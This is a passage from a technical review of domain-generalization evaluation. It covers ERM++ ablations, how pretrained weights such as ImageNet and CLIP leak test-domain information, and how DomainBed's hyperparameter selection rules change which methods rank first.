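The first factor is training length. ERM++ trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then divides the learning rate by ten and continues. It does this twice and stops at the third plateau, or at four times DomainBed's number of steps. Then it trains again from the beginning with the same schedule on all the data except the test domain, including the 20% previously used for validation. Teterwak and colleagues defend this as fair because earlier methods also used the validation labels, if only to choose hyperparameters. But the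 rival methods in their comparison did not get this second run.

The other pieces of ERM++ protect what the network learned in pretraining. A new task needs a new final layer, which starts with random weights and sends large, noisy gradients into the rest of the network. The "warm start" therefore trains only this layer for the first 500 steps. ERM++ also unfreezes the batch-normalization layers that DomainBed freezes, because the noise from the batch statistics discourages overfitting. Finally, it replaces the standard pretrained ResNet-50 with one trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of an image and trains the network to make consistent predictions.

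Teterwak and colleagues started from ERM with unfrozen batch normalization, at 63.7%, and added the pieces one at a time, in the order of the table, until they reached 68.9%. They also measured the effect of removing each piece from the finished recipe.

| Piece | Gain when added in turn | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Retraining on all data | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Warm start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
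| Automatic training length | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| AugMix weights | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Unfrozen batch normalization | (in the starting point) | 0.6 |

Weight averaging matters most by either measure. Exactly how much it contributes is uncertain, because the PACS score in the row without averaging (72.3%) is inconsistent with that row's printed average. If the PACS score is right, removing weight averaging loses 5.0 points rather than 3.0.

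The smaller numbers are less reliable. Retraining on all data added 0.4 points on DomainNet in the first experiment, but removing it in the second lowered the score there by 5.0 points. The whole benefit of automatic training length came from VLCS in the first experiment, but VLCS did slightly better without it in the second. Some of this disagreement could be a real interaction, since longer training produces more varied weights to average. Some could also be chance, since the removal scores have no error bars.

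### The totals, and what the rivals cost

The abstract claims a gain of over 5 points with a ResNet-50 and over 15 with a ViT-B/16, a larger transformer. With the ResNet-50, ERM++ scores 68.9% against 64.2% for ERM in the same table, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain is over 5 points when measured against DomainBed's older figure of 63.3%. Of the 4.7 points, 1.3 come from the AugMix weights, which leaves 3.4 for everything else.

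With the ViT, ERM++ scores 78.6% and ERM 61.1%, a gap of 17.5 points. The baseline was very weak here, scoring lower than ERM with the smaller ResNet-50. The ERM network presumably started from CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million captioned images and was the usual choice at the time. CLIP can classify images with no further training by matching them to the names of the classes, and Teterwak and colleagues report scores for this method that average 68.3% on the same datasets. Ordinary ERM training thus appears to have made the network seven points worse than no further training, though it did help on one of the five datasets, Terra Incognita. ERM++ reaches 76.9% with CLIP's weights, and the remaining 1.7 points come from switching to another pretrained network, DINOv2.

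Teterwak and colleagues also compare ERM++ with two strong methods built on ERM. MIRO adds a penalty that keeps the features similar in content to the pretrained network's. DiWA trains many networks with different hyperparameters and averages their weights. The table gives compute relative to ERM++ trained for DomainBed's usual number of steps.

| ResNet-50 | Average (%) | Runs for tuning | Training compute |
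|---|---|---|---|
| ERM++, usual number of steps | 68.4 | 2 | 1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 | 2 | up to 4 |
| MIRO + SWAD | 68.1 | 4 | 2 |
| DiWA | 68.0 | 60 | 15 |

Only the shorter version of ERM++ clearly uses less compute than MIRO, since the full version can use twice as much. DiWA uses by far the most, and its figure may be too low, because sixty runs at MIRO's rate would come to 30.

The accuracies also come from different setups, because ERM++ starts from the AugMix weights, while MIRO + SWAD and DiWA start from the standard ones. ERM++'s lead depends on its better starting weights. With the standard weights it scores 67.6%, which is 0.5 points below MIRO + SWAD and 0.4 below DiWA. Teterwak and colleagues describe this as matching earlier work, which seems fair given how simple the recipe is.

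A more informative experiment adds the rival methods to ERM++. Adding MIRO improves plain ERM by 1.7 points, SWAD by 1.2 and ERM++ by 0.5. DiWA's gain falls from 3.8 points to 0.4, though in a reduced form that averages only three networks. So better training can also provide most of what these methods add to a weak baseline. MIRO still helps ERM++ on some datasets, adding 2.2 points on Terra Incognita and 1.6 on OfficeHome, but it loses 1.0 on PACS.

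### Is ERM++ still a baseline?

One could object that ERM with this many additions is a new method rather than a baseline. Researchers have treated weight averaging as both. Cha and colleagues published SWAD, which uses weight averaging, as a domain-generalization method in 2021, and two years later Teterwak and colleagues made weight averaging part of a baseline. Song and colleagues call a comparison between DGSAM and SWAD "not entirely fair" because DGSAM is a single optimizer and SWAD is a kind of ensemble.

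It's hard to find a rule that decides whether ERM++ is a baseline or a method. If a baseline is anything that ignores domain labels in its loss, ERM++ qualifies, but so does MIRO. Teterwak and colleagues prefer techniques that add no penalty weight to tune, which excludes MIRO but admits DiWA. Excluding DiWA requires a limit on compute, which might also exclude the full ERM++. Whatever the rule, ERM++ should arguably be treated as a method, because Teterwak and colleagues chose the AugMix weights after comparing four sets of pretrained weights by accuracy on the test domains, and readers would want to know that about any new method.

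For measuring a gain, though, it makes little difference whether ERM with general techniques added is called a baseline or a competitor. Researchers can run ERM and a method with a new penalty, each with and without the techniques, and the four results show what the penalty adds in both situations. The name matters when only one of the two methods is given the techniques.

How strong a baseline must be depends on the claim. Plain ERM is enough to show that a penalty has some effect, if both sides train in the same way. A claim that practitioners should adopt the penalty needs a baseline with weight averaging, since they can add averaging with almost no extra compute. A method that adds nothing on top of averaging may still be worth using if it gives the same benefit with less compute. DGSAM without SWAD scores 67.2%, slightly more than SWAD's 66.9%, but each of its training steps takes about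 one and a half times as long as ERM's.

A comparison therefore has to account for how much compute each method gets. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares a method that randomly resets a network's weights to their pretrained values during training with ERM, ensembles of 18 networks and DiWA. It reports how much compute each one needs relative to ERM, both in training and in use.

Some techniques can't be combined. SWAD needs validation data to decide where its averaging starts and stops, so it can't be used while retraining on all the data. Teterwak and colleagues therefore removed the retraining from ERM++ before adding SWAD. This version scored 68.0%, which was 0.3 points higher than the 67.7% for ERM++ with its own simpler averaging and no retraining. The same result would have looked like a loss of 0.9 points if they had compared it with the full ERM++.

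## How much of a gain comes from the network and its pretrained weights?

Better starting weights for the same ResNet-50 add 1.3 points to ERM++'s accuracy. A larger network or a different kind of pretraining can change accuracy far more, often by more than any DG method does.

### A larger network

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose a ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18 because larger ResNets were known to generalize better. In the 2021 version of their paper, they measured the effect of this choice by running ERM with both networks, with and without augmentation.

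| ERM | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |

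Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a gain of 3.7 points for the larger network, based on averages of 62.8% and 66.6%. Those averages match the scores only if they include the two MNIST datasets, which don't use a ResNet. Over the five datasets where the network changes, the gain is 5.3 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM on the same datasets. The gain is only 1.7 points on VLCS and between 5.6 and 6.5 on each of the other four.

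Augmentation adds about half a point on average in their calculation, and 0.8 points over the five datasets with a ResNet-50. With the ResNet-50, it adds 4.6 points on Terra Incognita and 2.3 on PACS but lowers scores by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the other three. The Terra Incognita scores have standard errors of about two points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the ImageNet weights already provide part of the benefit, because they were pretrained with augmentation.

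They also suggest that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Two networks are too few to test this. If it's true, the reason may be that a network that is more accurate on ImageNet learns more from the training domains that also applies to new ones, or that it already learned what it needs for the test domain during pretraining.

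### Probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues (CVPR 2024) tried to tell these apart by training the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels, in two ways. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new last layer, so the predictions use features from pretraining. Fine-tuning trains every layer, as DomainBed does. Both used the ERM loss on the training domains.

When there is enough training data, fine-tuning the whole network usually beats probing, which trains only one layer. It did on PACS (85.3% against 67.3%) and Terra Incognita (48.1% against 37.6%), but the two were close on VLCS (77.1% against 76.0%), and probing did better on OfficeHome (67.9% against 65.5%). That 2.4-point gain is slightly larger than CORAL's lead over ERM on OfficeHome in DomainBed.

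Yu and colleagues then used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far some of the test domains are from ImageNet. FID compares the means and covariances of image features in two collections, and a smaller FID means the collections are more alike.

| Test domain | FID to ImageNet | Probing | Fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57.0 | 79.7 | 75.7 | +4.0 |
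| OfficeHome, art | 62.2 | 64.0 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78.3 | 77.7 | 73.9 | +3.8 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92.3 | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| PACS, photo | 103.8 | 97.7 | 97.4 | +0.3 |
| PACS, art | 128.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoon | 148.5 | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| PACS, sketch | 209.7 | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |

Probing does best on the domains that most resemble ImageNet. On four domains, including the real photographs of OfficeHome and DomainNet, Yu and colleagues also found that test accuracy rose as they froze more of the network's layers.

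They conclude that information about the test domain leaks in through the pretrained weights. When the test domain consists of photographs, as ImageNet does, the network has in effect already trained on very similar images. A DG method that merely preserves the pretrained features would then get credit for generalizing from the training domains.

The pattern has exceptions. Terra Incognita consists entirely of real photographs, yet fine-tuning clearly wins at three of its four camera locations, so photographs evidently don't always resemble ImageNet images. At the fourth location, probing leads by 0.2 points with a standard error of 5.4, which Yu and colleagues count as a win for probing.

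To find weights that leak less, they repeated the comparison on OfficeHome with other networks and kinds of pretraining. Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. MoCo and SimCLR, for example, train a network to recognize when two altered images come from the same original.

| OfficeHome | Probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
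| ViT-B/16, with labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR-v2 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Probing beats fine-tuning for all three networks pretrained with labels, but for none of the networks pretrained without labels. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers compare domain-generalization methods on networks that start from self-supervised weights or are trained from scratch.

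### Leaked labels or damaged features?

Probing can also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning damages good features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on ten datasets with shifted test data. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on data like the training data, compared with 83% for probing, but 59% on the shifted data, compared with 66% for probing.

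They explain this with a simple linear model. Let the rows of *X* be the training inputs, *Y* the correct outputs, *B* the pretrained features and *v* the last layer. The training loss and its gradient with respect to the features are

$$L(v,B)=\lVert XB^{\top}v-Y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

If the training data don't vary in some direction *u*, then *Xu* = 0, so the gradient doesn't change the features in that direction. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions the training data cover. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

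A small example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the pretrained feature is already *x*₁ + *x*₂, but *x*₂ is zero in all the training data. The last layer multiplies the feature by a number that starts at 0. Probing raises this number to 1, which gives the correct answer everywhere. Fine-tuning with very small steps also changes the feature, and ends with a multiplier of 0.79 and the feature 1.27*x*₁ + *x*₂. The prediction is then *x*₁ + 0.79*x*₂, which is correct on the training data but underestimates the contribution of *x*₂ by 21%.

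The damage happens because the last layer starts out wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network (LP-FT), which scored 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted data. ERM++'s warm start is a short version of this method.

These experiments weaken the claim that a win for probing shows that ImageNet labels leaked. Kumar and colleagues started from MoCo-v2 and CLIP, neither of which learned from ImageNet labels, and probing still won on average. Fine-tuning could win when they used the weaker features of the original MoCo. On OfficeHome, replacing the weights pretrained with labels with MoCo-v2 cut probing accuracy by 24.5 points. Probing may have stopped winning there because less information leaked or because the features were worse, and the comparison doesn't show which.

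The explanations also overlap. Kumar and colleagues say that pretrained features can be good because pretraining included data like both the training and the test domains, which is close to what Yu and colleagues mean by leakage. But researchers should change the weights if the problem is leakage, and how they fine-tune if it is distortion.

### The rankings with self-supervised weights

Yu and colleagues next reran ten methods with two sets of self-supervised weights. They dropped Terra Incognita because its results fluctuate widely, and added NICO++. NICO++ has 88,866 photographs in 60 classes and six domains, such as grass, water and dim light. The table gives each method's lead over ERM, averaged over five datasets, with its rank in brackets.

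| Method | ResNet-50, with labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 (1) | +3.3 (1) | +1.9 (1) |
| CORAL | +1.3 (2) | +2.1 (3) | +0.1 (3) |
| Fishr | +0.7 (3) | −0.3 (8) | 0.0 (6) |
| SagNet | +0.6 (4) | −0.5 (9) | −0.6 (9) |
| Mixup | +0.1 (5) | +0.6 (4) | 0.0 (4) |
| ERM | 0 (6) | 0 (6) | 0 (5) |
| RSC | −0.6 (7) | +2.1 (2) | +0.1 (2) |
| GroupDRO | −2.0 (8) | −0.9 (10) | −0.6 (8) |
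| IRM | −2.0 (9) | −0.3 (7) | −0.2 (7) |
| MMD | −3.8 (10) | +0.2 (5) | −4.8 (10) |

With MoCo-v2 weights, RSC rises from seventh to second and Fishr falls from third to eighth. SWAD comes first every time, including when Yu and colleagues train from scratch. They suggest that dropping features (RSC) and seeking flat regions of the loss (SWAD) depend less on leaked information than other approaches.

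The ranks exaggerate some of these changes. With the ViT, the methods ranked second to ninth are within 0.8 points of each other, and second-placed RSC is 0.1 points ahead of ERM. SWAD's lead is more convincing, though it shrinks by about two fifths on the ViT.

The old and new rankings differ in much more than the weights. The old ranking uses published scores, most of them from DomainBed, with SWAD's from Cha and colleagues and Fishr's from its inventors. For the new rankings, Yu and colleagues ran all the experiments themselves. They used a learning rate that falls over training, 10 hyperparameter draws instead of 20, and 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of DomainBed's 5,000. They also held out two domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++. Fishr may therefore have fallen because the weights changed or because someone other than its inventors tuned it.

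Most of MMD's change has an obvious cause other than the pretrained weights. Yu and colleagues lowered the range for its penalty weight tenfold because the training loss didn't fall otherwise. With MoCo-v2, MMD's score on DomainNet rose from 23.4% to 39.3%, which accounts for nearly all of its move from tenth to fifth. IRM's deficit on DomainNet shrank from 7 points to 0.2. This fits the suspicion that DomainBed's short training held IRM back, though the pretrained weights changed at the same time. Running all ten methods with the labelled weights under the new settings would show what the pretrained weights contributed, but the published comparison doesn't include that run.

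Yu and colleagues also compared the ranking of methods under each set of pretrained weights with the ranking from training from scratch, where pretraining can't leak anything. The rank correlation is 0.261 for the weights pretrained with labels, 0.576 for the self-supervised MoCo-v2 weights and 0.600 for MoCo-v3, also self-supervised. They take this as evidence that self-supervised weights give a better measure of generalization.

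Ten methods are too few to support that conclusion. The lowest of these correlations has an approximate 95% interval of −0.44 to 0.77, and the highest has one of −0.05 to 0.89, so the two are hard to tell apart. Yu and colleagues also ran the self-supervised and from-scratch experiments themselves, which could make those rankings agree for reasons unrelated to leakage. The ranks in the table above give a correlation of 0.60 between the labelled ResNet-50 and the MoCo-v3 ViT, so the ranking that supposedly suffers from leakage agrees with the MoCo-v3 ranking as closely as the from-scratch ranking does.

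### What CLIP has already seen

ImageNet contains few sketches or cartoons, so at least some of the test domains in PACS are new to a network pretrained on ImageNet. Those domains are much less new to CLIP and similar models, whose pretraining images come from the web.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, compared the share of renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) in ImageNet and LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images. They then labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on the labels to sort the rest. Even at a strict threshold, 7.9% of the LAION images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000).

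To find out how much those renditions matter, they trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets after they removed images of the wrong type.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

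When CLIP was trained without renditions such as sketches, it lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. Removing copies of test images from the training data leaves other renditions in place. An earlier version of LAION still contained about 11 million renditions after images very similar to the test sets were removed. A test sketch may therefore be new to a model that has already been trained on other sketches.

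These models are far less accurate than the CLIP models that DG papers start from, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues can only infer that the result holds at larger scales. The 17.8% also shows that natural images teach the model something about renditions. Still, when a DG experiment starts from CLIP and holds out the sketches in PACS, the model was probably already trained on a great many sketches.

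A model can misclassify an image even if it saw similar ones in pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, a later paper from the ERM++ group, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found that a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Alignment, measured before fine-tuning, was a better predictor. It is the similarity between the model's representation of the image and its representation of a phrase like "a photo of a dog" with the correct class name. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero on some poorly aligned images and close to perfect on well-aligned ones.

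### Do DG methods still add anything?

Teterwak and colleagues used alignment to split the test images of the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST. They removed the images with the lowest alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and those with the highest, which often had the class name written in them. Then they trained many methods on the full training domains, starting from an open version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16. The last row of the table is for a model that was also trained on part of the test domain.

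| Method | All test images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO + weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder to guide training. It beats ERM by 12.6 points, ten times CORAL's lead over ERM on the same datasets in DomainBed. By this measure, DG methods matter more with CLIP than they did with a ResNet-50.

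But ERM is a poor baseline here, since it scores 6 points below CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIPood beats CLIP without fine-tuning by 6.6 points, and about three quarters of that gain comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rises from 33.2% to 58.5%. On the other four datasets, the gain averages two points.

Most of the methods that do well average weights or keep the network close to CLIP, so much of their gain over ERM seems to come from avoiding damage to the pretrained weights. CORAL does neither and scores slightly below ERM. Training the last layer first, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, raises ERM's score by only 0.8 points, so in this setting most of the damage must have a cause other than an untrained last layer.

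Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features and mostly fail to learn new ones. Their evidence is the large drop on poorly aligned images, 27.6 points for CLIPood. But part of that drop occurs because the images are harder. Objects in them tend to be smaller, and even the model trained on the test domain loses 15.2 points. CLIPood also beats ERM by 10.1 points on these images, so its gains aren't limited to what CLIP had already learned.

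How much a method adds to CLIP depends heavily on who runs ERM. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) proposes HAM, which merges models trained on the source domains. With a ViT-B/16, CLIP scores 70.3% without training, ERM 74.3% and HAM 79.0%. ERM improves on CLIP by 4 points in this paper, but it lost 6 points in the experiments of Teterwak and colleagues and 7 in the ERM++ paper, presumably on the same datasets. ERM's effect on CLIP therefore varies by more than 10 points between papers, over twice the 4.7 points that HAM gains on ERM.

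HAM leads ERM by 4.7 points on the larger network, compared with 4.1 points on CLIP's ResNet-50. The HAM paper presents this lead as proof that DG techniques remain essential with a stronger backbone. Other methods gain less, with IRM at 75.8% and MMD at 74.6%. But HAM merges models, which is close to weight averaging, so ERM with weight averaging would have been a more informative baseline.

On the easiest datasets there is hardly any room left for a method to help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports ERM with a linear classifier on PACS for nine pretrained networks:

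| PACS, linear ERM | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 95.4 |

The ninth is a base CLIP network that divides images into larger patches, at 95.0%. The choice of network changes the result by 11 points. The paper's own method, DI-ERM, gives the classifier information about the domain and usually helps, but its gain is marginal or disappears on the largest networks. It adds 0.8 points with the large DINOv3 network. No method could add more than 1.4 points with the large CLIP network, because ERM already gets 98.6% right.

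### Which weights should a comparison allow?

Yu and colleagues accept strong weights in practice, and say that anyone who wants the highest accuracy should use the strongest available. Their recommendation is meant for evaluating methods, because test accuracy no longer shows what a method carried over from the training domains if pretraining has already covered the unseen domain.

The main argument for allowing strong weights is that people use them. Teterwak and colleagues call CLIP pretraining the more realistic setting, and a method that helps only with weaker weights is of little use to someone who starts from CLIP. RSC's gain of 2.1 points with MoCo-v2 almost disappeared with a better self-supervised network. Self-supervised weights also have leakage, since MoCo-v2 learns from ImageNet's photographs, though without their labels. Training from scratch avoids the problem, but PACS and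 VLCS are too small for it.

The appeal to realism works only if the test domain is also realistic. CLIP has probably seen plenty of sketches, so its score on PACS is a fair guide for someone who wants to classify sketches. It is a much weaker guide for a hospital whose scans never appeared on the web. Yu and colleagues cite medicine as a field where privacy and cost keep data scarce, and Teterwak and colleagues expect that there will always be specialized data on which large pretrained models fail. Among the usual benchmarks, Terra Incognita may be the closest to such data. CLIPood scores 58.5% there, while a model trained on the test location scores 92.4%.

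Researchers can also keep the strong weights and change what they test on. The split by alignment does this with little effort, but each pretrained model needs its own split. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried two other approaches. In one, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets at varying distances from ImageNet. Existing methods for fine-tuning CLIP performed about equally on the nearer datasets, while the paper's own method did better on the more distant ones. A benchmark of familiar domains could have missed that difference.

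They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet by training it until its features for DomainNet images looked like its features for random noise. The resulting model's average accuracy on DomainNet was 42.2%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had the same extra training without the forgetting. Its accuracy on the 33 other datasets was also lower, at 45.5% compared with 49.7%, and it still recognized 45.5% of DomainNet's sketches. The forgetting was incomplete and damaged other abilities, so this model is a rough substitute for one that never saw those domains.

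Any rule about pretrained weights also has to cover more than the backbone. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) train an image network to match CLIP's text representation of each class name. They chose text because they measured a lot of information about the domain in image encoders such as CLIP's and DINOv2, but almost none in text encoders. Their method can also train image networks that didn't come from CLIP. A results table might then list a method like this and ERM under the same backbone, although only one of them used CLIP's pretraining.

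## How do the tuning budget and the selection rule change the winner?

Even when two methods start from the same pretrained network, which one scores higher can depend on how researchers choose the hyperparameters. In ordinary machine learning, researchers set aside some labelled data for validation, train a model with each setting, and keep the model with the highest validation accuracy. This works because the validation data have the same distribution as the test data.

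Researchers in domain generalization have no validation data from the test domain, so they validate on other data and assume that accuracy there carries over. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this assumption is part of the method, and that a DG algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. They also note that some earlier papers don't explain how the hyperparameters were chosen, so readers can't rule out the use of test data.

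### Three selection rules

DomainBed has three rules for selecting one trained model from many. Suppose the test domain is the sketches in PACS and a researcher has drawn 20 hyperparameter settings.

Under training-domain validation, the researcher splits the photos, paintings and cartoons 80/20, trains one model per setting on the larger part of each, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts combined. This assumes that the training and test domains are similar enough that the best model on the held-out images is also the best on sketches.

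Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the move to a new domain. For each setting, the researcher trains three extra models, each on two of the three training domains, and tests each model on the domain left out. The researcher then takes the setting with the highest average and trains with it on all three domains. For 20 settings, this requires 60 extra models. The method assumes that domains are like random draws from a larger population, so that going from two of them to the third resembles going from all three to sketches.

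In oracle selection, the researcher checks each model on 20% of the labelled sketches, picks the best, and reports its accuracy on the other 80%. This needs no assumption about how domains relate, but the task doesn't allow labelled sketches to be used for choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept oracle selection as a way to benchmark methods. They include it because it gives an idea of how well a method could do if someone found the right setting.

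Oracle selection here uses only the final state of each model, to limit the use of test data, whereas the other rules can also select an earlier training step. The oracle score is therefore not an upper limit on the scores under the other rules. IRM scores 33.9% on DomainNet under training-domain validation but 28.0% under oracle selection, presumably because some of its models got worse late in training.

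The table shows what the rule alone does to ERM in the 2021 version of the DomainBed paper.

| ERM | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7 | 97.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
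| Oracle selection | 57.8 | 97.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |

Oracle selection adds 2.1 points on average (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give 2.3 in their text). Nearly all of this comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where it adds 6.3 and 6.9 points. The gain on Terra Incognita is about three times SWAD's gain over ERM in the same setup. An author who tuned plain ERM on the test locations could report 53.0% and appear to beat SWAD, which scored 50.0% without being tuned on them.

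The rule also changes which method comes first. The table gives the best of the fourteen methods on each dataset, with its accuracy.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ARM (56.2) | DANN (40.7) | IRM (67.7) |
| Rotated MNIST | ARM (98.2) | ARM (98.1) | ARM (98.1) |
| VLCS | CORAL (78.8) | CORAL (78.7) | CDANN (79.9) |
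| PACS | SagNet (86.3) | MTL (83.7) | MMD and VREx (87.2) |
| OfficeHome | CORAL (68.7) | CORAL (68.5) | CORAL (68.4) |
| Terra Incognita | SagNet (48.6) | Mixup (48.7) | Mixup (54.4) |
| DomainNet | CORAL (41.5) | CORAL (41.1) | CORAL (41.8) |

The winner changes with the selection rule on four of the seven datasets. Some of these changes could be due to chance, but not all of them are small. On VLCS, CDANN ties with ERM under training-domain validation and leads it by 2.3 points under oracle selection.

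CORAL has the best average over all seven datasets under every selection rule. In the 2020 version, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods, the winner did depend on the rule. CORAL led under training-domain validation, but MMD led under the other two rules, and IRM rose from eighth under training-domain validation to second under oracle selection. Only 1.2 points separated first from last under oracle selection, so small changes in score could reorder the methods.

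### The reversal on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, a dataset from the paper that introduced IRM, shows most clearly how a selection rule can determine whether a method appears to work. Each digit is coloured red or blue. Its label depends on its shape, but the dataset's designers flipped the label at random for 25% of the images, so a model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

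Suppose the third domain is the test domain. A model that uses only colour gets about 85% right on held-out data from the first two domains, while a model that uses only shape gets 75%. Training-domain validation therefore favours the colour model, which then scores 10% on the test domain, as ERM did. When either of the other domains is the test domain, the training data include the third domain, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. Colour is then nearly useless on average, so validation doesn't favour the colour model. ERM scored 71.7% and 72.9% on those two test domains.

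| Colored MNIST | ERM | IRM | VREx | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, training-domain validation | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Average, leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Average, oracle selection | 57.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| Reversed domain, training-domain validation | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Reversed domain, leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
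| Reversed domain, oracle selection | 28.7 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 50.6 |

The invariance penalties look useless with training-domain validation, but with oracle selection IRM beats ERM by 9.9 points and VREx beats ERM by 9.2. All of IRM's lead comes from the reversed domain, where it scores 29.8 points more than ERM. On the other two domains, IRM and ERM are within half a point of each other.

Some of the 20 IRM models trained for that domain must have relied less on colour. Training-domain validation did not select them, because ignoring colour lowers accuracy on the training domains.

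Even the oracle result is less impressive than a ten-point lead suggests. On the reversed domain, guessing without using the image would score 50%, and classifying by shape would score 75%. IRM scores 58.5%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. MMD scores 50.6%, about the same as guessing, yet it beats ERM there by 21.9 points. MMD's average lead of 5.5 points over ERM therefore seems to come from models that learned almost nothing that holds in the reversed domain.

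Leave-one-domain-out validation lowers ERM's score. Suppose the test domain is now the first, so the researcher trains on the second and third. Holding out one of these leaves a single domain for training. A model trained only on the second domain learns the colour rule, because colour predicts the label 80% of the time there and digit shape only 75%, and it gets 10% right on the third. A model trained only on the third learns the opposite rule and gets 20% right on the second. The average is 15%, while a model that has learned nothing gets 50%, so this validation method favours settings or early training steps at which the network has barely learned anything. ERM scored 50.0% on the first domain when selected this way.

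Invariance penalties can't help in these validation runs because they compare training domains, and each run has only one. The problem would be less severe with more training domains.

Comparing methods under different selection rules can mix the effect of the method with the effect of the rule. For example, comparing IRM under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation would show a gap of 16.2 points. IRM's lead over ERM when both use oracle selection accounts for 9.9 of those points, and ERM's own gain from oracle selection accounts for the other 6.3.

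Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, build a better validation set without test data. They first train a network to produce a representation from which, together with the class label, a second network can predict the domain. On Colored MNIST, this representation should capture colour, since the domains differ only in how colour relates to the label. For each validation image, they then find an image of the other class with the most similar representation and add it to the validation set. This pairs each red digit with a red digit that has the other label. A classifier that uses colour gets only 50% accuracy on this set, while one that uses shape still gets about 75%.

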